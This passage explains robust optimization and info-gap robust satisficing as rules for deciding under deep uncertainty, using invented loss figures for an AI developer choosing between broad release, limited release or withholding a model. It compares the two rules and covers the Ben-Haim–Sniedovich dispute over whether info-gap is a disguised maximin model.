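# Robust satisficing and robust optimization as rules for deciding whether to deploy or scale AI

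## What are the two rules, and when does a decision call for them?

Robust optimization and robust satisficing are two rules for choosing among options when there are no reliable probabilities. Engineers have used such rules to design structures, and policy analysts to compare climate policies. A company that has just built an artificial intelligence (AI) system faces a similar decision.

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can release it to everyone, release it to a few vetted users, or hold it back. Broad release does the most good if few people misuse the model, but the developer does not know how many will. Misuse of earlier models gives some indication, but the new model can do things they could not.

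The numbers in this example are invented. Let u be the number of serious misuses per 100,000 users, and let G(r,u) be the loss, in millions of dollars, if the developer chooses option r and the rate turns out to be u. The loss includes both the harm done and the benefits people go without. Broad release has a loss of 10u. Limited release has a loss of 20 + 2u, because it forgoes 20 in benefits but reaches far fewer users. Holding the model back has a loss of 40 whatever u is. The developer's best estimate of the rate, ũ, is 2. At that rate the three losses are 20, 24 and 40, so broad release looks best. But ũ may be badly wrong, and at a rate of 12 the losses are 120, 44 and 40.

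### Where expected value gets stuck

The usual rule for such choices is to maximize expected value (or, with losses, to minimize expected loss). The decision maker multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and picks the option with the best total. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, describes this as the dominant approach where people know the probabilities, and says the most common argument for it is that luck evens out over many cases. If compulsory safety belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, then about 100 fewer people will actually die each year.

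That argument depends on a large number of road accidents. Hansson contrasts it with a single choice between a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one. The first has the lower expected number of deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but choosing it doesn't guarantee that fewer people will die. When one rule is applied across many decisions, the outcomes partly average out. Hansson thinks even this fails for something like a nuclear war, since no number of other good decisions would make up for the loss.

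A more basic problem for the developer is where to get the probabilities. Suppose the misuse rate will be either 2 or 12. An analyst who puts the chance of the high rate at 2 percent gets an expected loss of 22 for broad release and 24.4 for limited release, and recommends broad release. A colleague who puts it at 10 percent gets 30 and 26, and recommends limited release. A third, who puts it at 90 percent, would hold the model back. All three have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the probability of the high rate and have very little evidence about it.

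In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the relevant distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to assemble such a group. A company that insures houses against fire faces risk. The AI developer also faces risk when it forecasts server failures, but it faces uncertainty about misuse of a new capability because it has no such group of instances.

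Luce and Raiffa's standard 1957 text on games and decisions sorts decisions into three classes. Under certainty, each action has one known result, and under risk, each possible result has a known probability. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not meaningful. Hansson points out that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between risk and uncertainty. When he left home without an umbrella, for example, he did not know the probability of rain, but he knew it was above 5 percent and below 99 percent. The developer is in a similar position. It can be confident that somebody will misuse the model and that most users will not, but have no way to tell whether 2 percent or 10 percent of users will misuse it.

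Analysts now call this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of how actions lead to results. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a taxonomy by the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues that separates how deep the uncertainty is from where it lies, so a person can be fairly sure about one part of an analysis and very unsure about another. The uncertainty may be about a parameter, such as the misuse rate. It may be about the equations, since perhaps harm does not grow in proportion to misuse and 10u is the wrong formula for broad release. It may also be about what the analysis should include.

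None of this forces anyone to give up probabilities. Knight observed that people facing a single case tend to express their opinion as "a successes in b trials" and then treat it like any other probability. The philosopher John Broome similarly recommends that climate policymakers make the best guess they can and maximize expected value. The main reply, which Mogensen and Thorstad find in the literature on robustness, is that a policy that is best under one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under another that the evidence does not exclude. Writers in that literature concede that expected value is the right tool where people understand the risks well. So the case for a robust rule is strongest when, as with the developer's three analysts, the evidence allows probabilities that favor different options and the difference between those options is large.

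### Robust optimization

Both rules use a horizon of uncertainty, h, to express how wrong the best estimate might be. For each h, the set U(h) contains every possible value of u within a distance h of ũ, so the sets grow as h grows, and U(0) contains only ũ. In the example, U(3) contains every misuse rate from 0 to 5 (a rate cannot be negative).

Robust optimization, or min-max, fixes one horizon h0 and looks at the largest loss that each option could bring within it. The decision maker then takes the option for which that largest loss is smallest:

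choose r to minimize max { G(r,u) : u in U(h0) }

With h0 = 3, the worst rate is 5. Broad release would then lose 50, limited release 30 and holding back 40, so the developer chooses limited release. The developer must supply h0, and its value can change the decision. With h0 = 10, the worst rate is 12, and the developer holds the model back.

When people count results as gains instead of losses, they call the same rule maximin, because it maximizes the minimum gain. The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who introduced the principle of minimizing the maximum risk in a 1939 paper that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem (*Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). (Wald's "risk" is an expected loss, which differs from Knight's meaning.) In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald proved under fairly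 weak conditions that min-max solutions exist, drawing on the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The rule can be pictured as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an opponent who has seen the move then picks the most damaging u in the set. Using the rule means planning as if nature were hostile, but doesn't require believing that it is.

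Operations researchers, who use mathematics for planning and logistics, later applied the idea to problems with hundreds of linked choices, such as a production schedule that must work for every value of demand in a given set. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski did much of the work that made robust optimization a separate field. For the standard meaning of the term, Mogensen and Thorstad cite the 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui.

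### Robust satisficing

The second rule starts from the idea of a good enough result. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, doubted economists' assumption that people choose by ranking every possible outcome and calculating which action comes out highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He suggested that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called the dividing line an aspiration level, and his word for choosing this way, "satisficing", is still used.

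Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion, turned the idea into a way of ranking options under severe uncertainty. His theory came out of work on the reliability of mechanical systems, and he named it info-gap decision theory, after the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to find the ideal solution. Its central question, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, is how wrong data and models can be while the action still yields an adequate result. *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) uses the nested sets described above but puts no upper limit on h, because the decision maker usually does not know how large the error could be.

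Robust satisficing fixes a critical loss Gc, the largest loss the decision maker will accept, and asks how far u can stray from the best estimate before an option might exceed it. That distance is the option's robustness:

ĥ(r,Gc) = max { h : G(r,u) ≤ Gc for every u in U(h) }

The decision maker chooses the option with the largest ĥ. If an option already exceeds Gc at the best estimate, its robustness is zero.

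Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 30. Broad release loses 20 at the best estimate, which leaves a margin of 10. Each extra unit of misuse adds 10 to the loss, so the robustness of broad release is 1. Limited release has a smaller margin, 6, but each extra unit adds only 2, so its robustness is 3. Holding the model back loses 40, which exceeds the limit even at the best estimate. The developer chooses limited release because it has the highest robustness.

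| Option | Loss G(r,u) | Loss at ũ = 2 | Largest loss, h0 = 3 | Robustness ĥ, Gc = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 10u | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Limited release | 20 + 2u | 24 | 30 | 3 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In simple cases like this one, robustness is the margin at the best estimate divided by how fast errors reduce it. Ben-Haim derives the same kind of ratio for an investor choosing a portfolio. The numerator is the amount by which the forecast return exceeds the minimum the investor needs, and the denominator is a measure of how sensitive the portfolio is to forecast errors.

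Here the developer must supply Gc, and again the choice can depend on it. At a critical loss of 40, holding back never fails, so its robustness is unlimited and it ranks first. Ben-Haim has people calculate ĥ for a range of thresholds, rather than settle on one before they start, so they can see how an option tolerates less error as the requirement gets stricter. He also defines an opposite measure, the smallest departure from the estimate that would make a hoped-for windfall possible, but he expects most decision makers to use it only for fine-tuning.

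Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, explain robust satisficing in everyday terms. The robust satisficer first decides what would be good enough, then asks which option will achieve it under the widest range of future conditions. Their main example is a student choosing a college, who cannot know whether the best biology professor will leave or how it will feel to live there. Simon's reason for satisficing was the limits of the human mind, but they argue that the information is not available in the first place, so a person with unlimited powers of calculation would have the same problem.

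Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, developed a related method around the turn of the millennium. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), they run candidate policies through a large number of simulated futures, use search algorithms to find the conditions under which each policy fails, and then often redesign the policy and start again. An early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mix of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result in a given future and the best result available in that future. (In the developer's case, broad release at a misuse rate of 12 has a regret of 80, since it loses 120 where holding back loses 40.)

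Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret must be, and presume that users set the threshold themselves. RDM is also looser than info-gap theory in that its developers present it as a way to show decision makers the important trade-offs, and do not claim that it determines the best strategy.

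### The robust feasibility test

A third form needs both numbers, h0 and Gc. An option passes if

G(r,u) ≤ Gc for every u in U(h0)

and otherwise it fails. This is a robust feasibility test, and it ranks nothing. With h0 = 3 and Gc = 30, limited release just passes and the other two options fail.

Simon's 1955 procedure was an early version of robust satisficing. The decision maker first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. He thought chess players do this late in a game, when they look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. In an earlier draft with the same title, written for RAND, Simon (1953) stated the rule with an explicit number that every possible payoff had to reach.

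Simon acknowledged that such a search may turn up no acceptable action, or several. If there are several, he supposed that people take the first one they find. If there are none, he supposed that they look for new options, or that their aspirations fall until an option is acceptable. None of the developer's three options would be acceptable at h0 = 3 if the critical loss were 25.

AI release policies often take this pass-or-fail form. The developer names the dangers it will test for, sets a limit for each, and permits release if the model stays within the limits in every test. However, more than one option can pass. If the developer in the example raises its critical loss to 45, limited release and holding back both pass, and someone still has to choose between them on other grounds.

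## When do the two rules choose differently?

With the figures above, the developer chose limited release both with a horizon of 3 and with a critical loss of 30. With other figures, the two choices could have differed. A second invented version of the example, with simpler arithmetic, shows when the rules agree and when they differ.

This time u is the misuse rate divided by the developer's estimate of it, so ũ = 1. If u = 2, there is twice as much misuse as expected. U(h) contains every u ≥ 0 with |u − 1| ≤ h, so a horizon of 0.5 covers errors of up to 50 percent. Losses are still in millions of dollars, and a negative loss is a gain. Broad release loses 8u − 6, so it gains 6 if nobody misuses the model and loses 2 at the estimate. Limited release loses 2u + 3. Holding the model back loses 6.5 whatever u is. No option does better when misuse rises, so the worst case within a horizon is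 at the top of the range, where u = 1 + h.

| Option | Loss G(r,u) | Loss at ũ = 1 | Largest loss over U(h) | Robustness ĥ(r,Gc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 8u − 6 | 2 | 2 + 8h | (Gc − 2)/8, or 0 if Gc < 2 |
| Limited release | 2u + 3 | 5 | 5 + 2h | (Gc − 5)/2, or 0 if Gc < 5 |
| No release | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | unlimited if Gc ≥ 6.5, otherwise 0 |

The last two columns hold the same information, because an option's robustness is the value of h at which its largest loss equals Gc. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) uses this relation to decide how many animals customs officers should test in an imported herd. An official can read from one curve either how much error about the infection rate a cost limit allows for, or how much the government might have to pay at a given level of uncertainty.

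### Three properties of robustness

*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) sets out three properties of ĥ(r,Gc) that together explain when the rules lead to different choices.

Robustness trades off against performance. The sets U(h) are nested, so an option's largest loss can only rise or stay level as h grows. If the loss stays within a strict limit everywhere in U(h), it also stays within any looser limit there. Every horizon that is safe under the strict limit is therefore safe under the looser one, and the largest safe horizon cannot shrink when the limit is relaxed:

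Gc < Gc′ implies ĥ(r,Gc) ≤ ĥ(r,Gc′)

If the developer tightens its limit on losses from 6 to 5.5, the robustness of broad release falls from 0.5 to 0.4375 and that of limited release from 0.5 to 0.25. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim (2016) treats the slope of the curve relating robustness to the loss limit as the additional loss accepted for greater robustness. Here, tolerating one more unit of error means accepting 8 more in losses under broad release but only 2 more under limited release.

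The best option can change with the limit on expected cost. For a herd of 250 animals, Troffaes and Gosling found that an official who accepts an expected cost of up to 0.5 million should test 2 animals, which keeps the cost within that limit for infection probabilities up to about 0.0002. An official who accepts up to 4 million should test 13, which keeps the cost within the higher limit for probabilities up to about 0.0022.

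The second property concerns the predicted result. If the developer demands exactly the loss it expects from an option, that option has no robustness at all:

Gc = G(r,ũ) implies ĥ(r,Gc) = 0

For broad release, the expected loss is 2 and the largest loss is 2 + 8h, which exceeds 2 whenever h is above zero. Ben-Haim notes that the result holds only if the loss can always get worse as the uncertainty grows, a condition he calls non-satiation. The condition would fail if a filter absorbed the first 20 percent of extra misuse. The loss from broad release would then stay at 2 until u reached 1.2, and broad release would have a robustness of 0.2 at Gc = 2. The condition also fails for holding back, whose loss never changes.

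Ben-Haim concludes that engineers should not rank designs by their predicted results, since those predictions have no robustness to errors in the models. This conclusion goes a little further than the zero-robustness property supports. The misuse rate may well come in at or below the estimate even though the estimate has zero robustness. And if the condition holds for every option, then every option has zero robustness at its own predicted result, which gives no reason to prefer one over another. To choose between them on robustness, the developer has to look at how quickly each option's robustness grows as the limit is relaxed.

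The third property is that the robustness curves of two options can cross. At a limit of 5.5, broad release is more robust than limited release (0.4375 against 0.25), but at 6.2 it is less robust (0.525 against 0.6). Ben-Haim (2008) proves in *Info-Gap Economics* that, for a class of linear models, two curves cross at positive robustness exactly when the option with the better predicted result is also more sensitive to error. Broad release has a better predicted loss (2 against 5) and a steeper slope (8 against 2), so the curves must cross. They cross where (Gc − 2)/8 = (Gc − 5)/2, which gives Gc = 6 and a robustness of 0.5 for both options.

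Ben-Haim points out that the options on either side of a crossing can be very different, so a small change in the limit can bring a large change in policy. At a limit of 5.9 the developer would release the model to everyone, and at 6.1 only to vetted users. At 5.9, full release has a robustness of 0.4875 and vetted release 0.45, and at 6.1 the figures are 0.5125 and 0.55. These gaps are small, so the ranking is weak evidence for either option near a crossing.

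The slopes matter as much as the estimates, and they are hard to determine for AI systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models AI release as a game between an attacker and a defender. When both receive each new model, attacks are somewhat more frequent with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than with the much older GPT-4o (0.34 against 0.27). The defender's welfare hardly changes (from −13.79 to −13.22) because it depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on the level they share. If the same were true of the developer's model, extra misuse attempts would add much less than 8 to the loss. With a slope below 2, broad release would be more robust than limited release at every limit above 2, and the two curves would never cross.

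### Where the choices part

Under min-max the developer releases broadly for h0 below 0.5, releases to vetted users from 0.5 to 0.75, and holds the model back above 0.75. Under robust satisficing it releases broadly for Gc from 2 to 6, releases to vetted users from 6 to 6.5, and holds the model back from 6.5 up. (Below 2 every option has zero robustness, so the rule gives no guidance.) The choices for each pair of numbers are:

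| | Gc from 2 to 6 | Gc from 6 to 6.5 | Gc of 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 below 0.5 | Both: broad | Min-max: broad. Satisficing: limited | Min-max: broad. Satisficing: no release |
| h0 from 0.5 to 0.75 | Min-max: limited. Satisficing: broad | Both: limited | Min-max: limited. Satisficing: no release |
| h0 above 0.75 | Min-max: no release. Satisficing: broad | Min-max: no release. Satisficing: limited | Both: no release |

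An option passes the robust feasibility test if it keeps the loss within Gc throughout U(h0). If any option passes, both rules choose one that passes, because the min-max choice has a largest loss no greater than that option's and the robust satisficing choice has a robustness no smaller. In the three cells toward the upper right, both choices pass, so the rules disagree about which of two adequate options to take. In the three cells toward the lower left, no option passes, and the disagreement is more serious.

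Suppose the developer thinks misuse could be up to twice the estimate (h0 = 1) and cannot bear a loss above 5.5. The largest losses are 10 for broad release, 7 for limited release and 6.5 for no release, so under min-max the developer does not release the model. The robustness figures, in the same order, are 0.4375, 0.25 and 0, so under robust satisficing it releases the model to everyone. The two rules rank the three options in opposite order.

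Holding back is uncomfortable because it guarantees a loss of 6.5, and the developer has said it cannot bear more than 5.5. Both kinds of release would stay within that limit if the estimate were right. Min-max does not take the limit into account, so a developer following it gives up any chance of an acceptable result to avoid a loss greater than 6.5.

Broad release has a different drawback. It meets the limit only if misuse is less than about 44 percent above the estimate, and the developer believes the excess could be 100 percent. At that rate, the loss would be 10 under broad release, nearly twice the limit of 5.5, and 7 under limited release. Robustness measures how far misuse can exceed the estimate before the loss passes 5.5, not how large the loss becomes after that. This makes sense if any loss above 5.5 would bankrupt the developer, because further losses would make no difference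 to it. It makes much less sense if the losses are injuries to other people. However, broad release meets the limit at every misuse rate where limited release does, and at some where limited release does not, so it is at least as likely to meet the limit whatever the probabilities are.

A developer who minimizes the largest regret over U(1) would release broadly, even with the same horizon that leads to holding back under min-max. The largest regret is 3.5 for broad release and 9 for limited release. Holding back has a regret of 12.5 if nobody misuses the model, because it loses 6.5 where broad release would have gained 6. In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) studied how a seller should set prices without knowing what buyers will pay. They found that pricing schemes designed for one robustness criterion often did poorly on others,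 which they describe as a risk of overfitting to a criterion. Calling a decision "robust" therefore conveys little unless the decision maker also names the criterion.

A developer that knew both numbers would do better to look for a new option than to follow either rule, since no existing option passes the feasibility test. For example, if safeguards cut the loss from limited release to 1.25u + 3, down from 2u + 3, the largest loss over U(1) would fall to 5.5 and limited release would barely pass.

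The cells toward the upper right contain a milder oddity. At Gc = 7 robust satisficing leads to no release, so a developer that tolerates larger losses acts more cautiously. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, explains this by treating the limit as a level of ambition. A very risk-averse person aims for a modest result and gets a lot of robustness, while a risk-loving person aims high and accepts little. But if the developer had good reason to think misuse would stay within 40 percent of the estimate, holding back would be a poor choice, because it would lose 6.5 and broad release would lose at most 5.2.

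### Not releasing is an option with its own uncertainty

The "no release" option has unlimited robustness at 6.5 only because the example treats its loss as certain. Its loss formula doesn't contain u, so expanding the sets can't raise the loss. The same would be true of any option whose result the analyst writes down as a fixed number.

Ben-Haim's *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) starts from the same special case, in which people are fully confident about the value of changing nothing and so know whether it would meet their requirement. He considers an uncertain status quo more realistic, and says the argument can be extended to it.

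The developer's 6.5 might be wrong because the loss from holding a model back depends on how long the delay lasts, what users would have done with the model, and whether attackers get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight AI, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. It assigns a loss to each year of delay, adds the harm that accumulates before release, and allows that defenders who are denied the model may later acquire a substitute. A developer would struggle to estimate any of these precisely.

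Suppose the cost of holding back is an uncertain quantity v, with a best estimate of 6.5. When several quantities are uncertain, Ben-Haim gives each a weight that sets how quickly its range widens as h grows. Here U(h) contains every pair of u and v with |u − 1| ≤ h and |v − 6.5| ≤ sh, where s is the weight on the cost of holding back. Holding back now has a largest loss of 6.5 + sh and a robustness of (Gc − 6.5)/s. The formulas for the other two options stay the same.

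If s = 1, a horizon that allows for twice the expected misuse also allows the loss from holding back to reach 7.5, about 15 percent above its estimate. Under min-max, the developer still releases broadly for h0 below 0.5, but now chooses limited release from 0.5 to 1.5 and holds back only above 1.5. Under robust satisficing, it releases broadly for Gc up to 6, releases to vetted users from 6 to 8, and holds back only above 8. Holding back used to have unlimited robustness at Gc = 6.5, but now has none because the non-satiation condition applies to it too.

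At h0 = 1 and Gc = 5.5 the rules still disagree, but about how widely to release the model. The largest losses are 10, 7 and 7.5, so min-max leads to limited release, while robust satisficing leads to broad release as before. At this horizon, min-max leads to limited release instead of holding back whenever s is above 0.5, that is, whenever the loss from holding back could exceed its estimate by 8 percent. If s is 2 or more, the developer never holds back under either rule, because limited release then has a lower predicted loss and is no more sensitive to error.

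These results depend on s, and the example contains no data for choosing its value. Setting s to zero, as the original version did, is also a choice. A developer can at least show how its decision changes across a range of values for s.

Government agencies have had to make the same judgment about doing nothing. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) examines the response to the light brown apple moth, an Australian species first detected in the continental United States in Berkeley, California, in 2007. Officials feared crop damage and trade bans, and began an eradication program that included spraying pheromones from aircraft. Late that year, one estimate put crop losses at up to $2.6 billion a year if the moth reached the San Joaquin Valley uncontrolled. The Department of Agriculture later estimated losses of $694 million to $1.597 billion a year for the whole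 country. Several University of California entomologists thought the moth had been in the state for decades and was not damaging crops.

Ben-Haim and colleagues treat inaction as an option whose losses are also disputed, and they use figures typical of the case. Optimists expected no loss. Pessimists expected a loss of $1.1 billion a year and thought that intervention would not help. Activists thought a program costing $90 million would hold the annual loss to $550 million, but accepted that it might also cause other damage and cost more than the pessimists' figure. An official who assumed that inaction would certainly cost nothing, or certainly cost $1.1 billion a year, would have settled much of the dispute before comparing the options.

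### The same choice under two descriptions

An observer who sees only the developer's choice cannot tell which rule it followed. If the developer releases broadly because it needs to keep the loss within 5.5, the observer can describe this as min-max with a horizon of 0.4375, where the largest loss is 5.5 from broad release and 5.875 and 6.5 from the other options. If the developer holds the model back because it used min-max with h0 set at 1, the observer can describe that as robust satisficing with a critical loss of 6.5.

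Ben-Haim calls this the modeller's equivalence. To turn a robust satisficing choice into a min-max choice, the modeller uses the robustness of the chosen option as the horizon. To go the other way, the modeller uses the largest loss of the min-max choice as the limit. More than one value may work. In the example, any horizon below 0.5 would also explain the broad release. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich makes a stronger claim in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, where he calls info-gap's robustness model a maximin model "in disguise".

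But the modeller works out the horizon after seeing the choice, while the developer has to supply one beforehand. A horizon of 0.4375 makes min-max agree with a decision already made on other grounds, but it is no use to a developer that believes misuse might double. Ben-Haim therefore distinguishes the equivalence from what he calls the decision maker's preference. Two people can agree about the horizon and still choose differently if one of them also has a requirement to meet.

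In practice, the choice between the rules depends on whether the person can better defend a worst case or a limit on acceptable loss. A developer that limits its model to a small group of vetted users, and caps what each can do, might be able to put a ceiling on misuse. If it has no particular loss that it must avoid, it can use min-max without inventing one. Another developer might know from its cash reserves that it could survive a loss of 5.5 but have no idea how wrong its estimate of misuse is. It can use robust satisficing without naming a worst case.

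Ben-Haim thinks the second position is more common under severe uncertainty. An analyst using min-max has to know the greatest possible error in the model, which is a fact about the world. An analyst can calculate robustness with only a model and a requirement, though the result doesn't show how large the error actually is. He also argues that people know least about extreme events, so a decision that depends on a supposed worst case relies on their weakest information. Ben-Haim accepts min-max where analysts can plausibly say what the worst events are. But he warns against deriving a worst case from everything the laws of science allow, because the resulting decision may be too cautious to be useful.

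This is a good argument when the requirement is firm, for example when a regulator requires a failure probability below one in a million per year. A developer weighing harm to the public may have no such figure, and in the example, choosing a limit of 5.9 rather than 6.1 amounts to choosing broad release over limited release. Uncertainty about the limit can then make the decision as unreliable as uncertainty about the horizon can.

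Another objection, from a reader of Ben-Haim's 2019 article, is that info-gap analysis seems remarkably risk-averse. If losing $100 would bankrupt a firm, the reader wrote, the analysis seems to rule out every plan that might lose $100. Ben-Haim answered that the decision maker controls the trade-off between the quality of the outcome and confidence in achieving it. The objection applies more to a feasibility test with a wide horizon than to robust satisficing, which ranks broad release first at a loss limit of 5.5 even though broad release might lose far more.

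### The innovation dilemma

Choosing between broad and limited release is an example of what Ben-Haim calls an innovation dilemma. In such a dilemma, there are critical needs to meet, the current situation may or may not be adequate, and the innovation looks much better than current practice but is much more uncertain. The innovation has the better predicted result, but its worst-case result deteriorates faster as uncertainty grows, so the two options' robustness curves cross.

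Ben-Haim approaches the dilemma through two easy cases: people should change a status quo that is clearly unacceptable, and they have no reason to change one that is fine. The right option therefore depends on what the decision maker needs, and he rejects general advice such as "Always try to improve". This also explains why a stricter limit leads the developer to choose the bolder option. When the developer cannot bear a loss of more than 4, broad release is the only one of the three options that succeeds if the estimate is exactly right. Limited release would succeed only if misuse were at most half the estimate.

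The dilemma can also arise with existing technology. Ben-Haim illustrates it with a hole drilled in a metal plate, where stress concentrates around the edge. An engineer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The unpolished hole should be circular but may have small blemishes that raise the stress sharply. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round. The predicted stress concentration factor is 2.0 for the unpolished hole and 2.9 for the polished one, and lower is better. Their robustness curves cross at about 3.3. An engineer who needs a factor below 3.3 should leave the hole unpolished, and one who can accept a higher factor should polish it, even though the model predicts a worse result.

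Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous", partly because waiting would improve the information but also has drawbacks. A commenter on the 2019 article raised a related dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: nobody can understand the effects of a technology until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control. A developer that holds its model back learns little about how the public would misuse it, but if it releases the model to everyone, it may discover the misuse only once it is hard to control.

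The other difficulty is deciding whose needs count. Ben-Haim and colleagues let the user of the method decide what outcome is adequate. A developer that must earn revenue soon may set a limit that rules out holding back, and then find that broad release is its most robust option. The people exposed to the misuse would count different losses and set a different limit, so the same calculation could rank broad release last for them.

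## Is info-gap a sound way to measure robustness?

A developer that ranks its options by ĥ assumes that a larger ĥ means better protection against being wrong. Moshe Sniedovich, who calls the model behind ĥ a maximin model in disguise, thinks this assumption is mistaken. At the end of 2006 he began a campaign to contain the spread of info-gap theory in Australia, where it was popular with applied ecologists, and revived it at the end of 2021. Ben-Haim has known about the criticism almost from the start. Sniedovich (2022) recalls in *Review 2-2022* that Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures on the theory's flaws in 2007.

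The exchange has been bad-tempered. Sniedovich usually calls info-gap "voodoo decision theory", and Ben-Haim has called Sniedovich's discussion of it tendentious. But the main charges are mathematical, and small examples are enough to check most of them.

### The maximin theorem

In the 2006 edition of his book on info-gap, Ben-Haim described the theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich quotes this description in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* and answers it with a theorem that info-gap's robustness model is a special case of Wald's maximin model. He first published the argument in a journal in 2007, as *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, and gives the proof step by step in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008).

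In its general form, Wald's model is

max over d in D of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d,s) ]

This is the game against a hostile nature, with D as the set of decisions and f as the payoff. The set S(d) of states open to nature may depend on the decision d. Robust satisficing looks different at first, because it looks for the option r and the horizon h that solve

max { h ≥ 0 : G(r,u) ≤ Gc for every u in U(h) }

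The proof works by treating h as something the decision maker chooses. Let the decision d be the pair (r,h), let the state s be u, and let nature choose from U(h). Then define the payoff as

g(r,h,u) = h if G(r,u) ≤ Gc, and −∞ if G(r,u) > Gc

Take any pair (r,h). If option r keeps the loss within the limit everywhere in U(h), the payoff is h whatever nature does. If the limit fails at even one point of U(h), nature picks that point and the payoff is −∞. A decision maker who wants the largest guaranteed payoff therefore names the largest h that survives nature's search, along with the option that allows it:

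max over (r,h) of [ min over u in U(h) of g(r,h,u) ] = max over r of ĥ(r,Gc)

Sniedovich assumes here that every option meets the limit at the best estimate. He also gives a second version of the payoff, with 0 in place of −∞, that doesn't need this assumption, because an option that fails at the estimate then scores 0, the same robustness that info-gap theory assigns to it.

In this game, suppose the developer has a critical loss of 5.5. If it names broad release and a horizon of 0.4, the worst value nature can choose is u = 1.4. The loss is then 5.2, which is below 5.5, so the developer scores 0.4. If it names broad release and a horizon of 0.5, nature can choose u = 1.5, which raises the loss to 6 and makes the score −∞. The best possible score is 0.4375 with broad release and 0.25 with limited release, and these are the two options' robustness figures.

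Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also equates the model with the radius of stability. This is the radius of the largest ball around a system's nominal settings that contains no unstable point, so it measures how far the settings can move in any direction before the system might become unstable. Mathematicians used it in the early 1960s for formulas that solve differential equations numerically, and control engineers later used it to express how much modelling error a design can tolerate. If "stable" means that the loss is within Gc, and the nominal setting is ũ, then the radius of stability is ĥ(r,Gc).

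In reply to the maximin claim, Ben-Haim (2010) argued that the two strategies are not identical because they sometimes lead to different decisions. The min-max strategy he had in mind fixes the horizon beforehand, and it led to a different choice in the developer's case.

Sniedovich agrees that the fixed-horizon model cannot be equivalent to info-gap's. But he objects that it is the wrong model to compare, because it omits Gc and holds constant the quantity that robust satisficing maximizes. He likens the argument to concluding that Australia has no kangaroos after finding none in downtown Melbourne.

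Both men are right, because they are making different comparisons. Robust satisficing is an instance of Wald's general model, but it differs from min-max with a fixed h0. The theorem is also less damaging than it sounds, because the general model is so broad that fitting it doesn't make a rule good or bad. Even expected-value maximization fits if nature has only one state to choose from and f is the expected value.

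The proof does show that robust satisficing is a worst-case analysis inside each set U(h). Ben-Haim writes that info-gap "is not a worst-case analysis" because an info-gap model has no known worst case. That is true of the uncertainty as a whole, which usually has no stated limit, but an analyst calculating ĥ still has to find the worst point at each horizon considered.

This argument matters little to someone using the method, because an option's ranking is the same whatever the model is called. Ben-Haim accepts that techniques for solving max-min problems can often calculate info-gap robustness too, so analysts can borrow them. Sniedovich makes a more practical complaint in his working paper *Risk Analysis 101* (2012). He thinks that info-gap writers, by praising satisficing over optimizing, have hidden the connection to robust optimization and ignored about forty years of progress in that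 field, where requirements of the form "stay within this limit for every u in the set" are routine. Ben-Haim does not really contest the mathematics here either. He writes that a satisficer and an optimizer might both be optimizing something, but that they differ in what they expect from the outcome.

So the claim that info-gap is radically new fails, and the main practical harm is that analysts missed earlier work on ĥ. Those who had met it under its older name would have known that people normally used it to measure tolerance of small disturbances around a nominal value, whereas Ben-Haim proposes it for cases where the nominal value may be badly wrong.

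### Searching outward from a poor estimate

Sniedovich's more serious charge is that the radius of stability is a local measure, because it depends only on what happens around the estimate. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) calls it "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty, by which he means a poor estimate, a vast range of possible values, and no likelihoods for those values.

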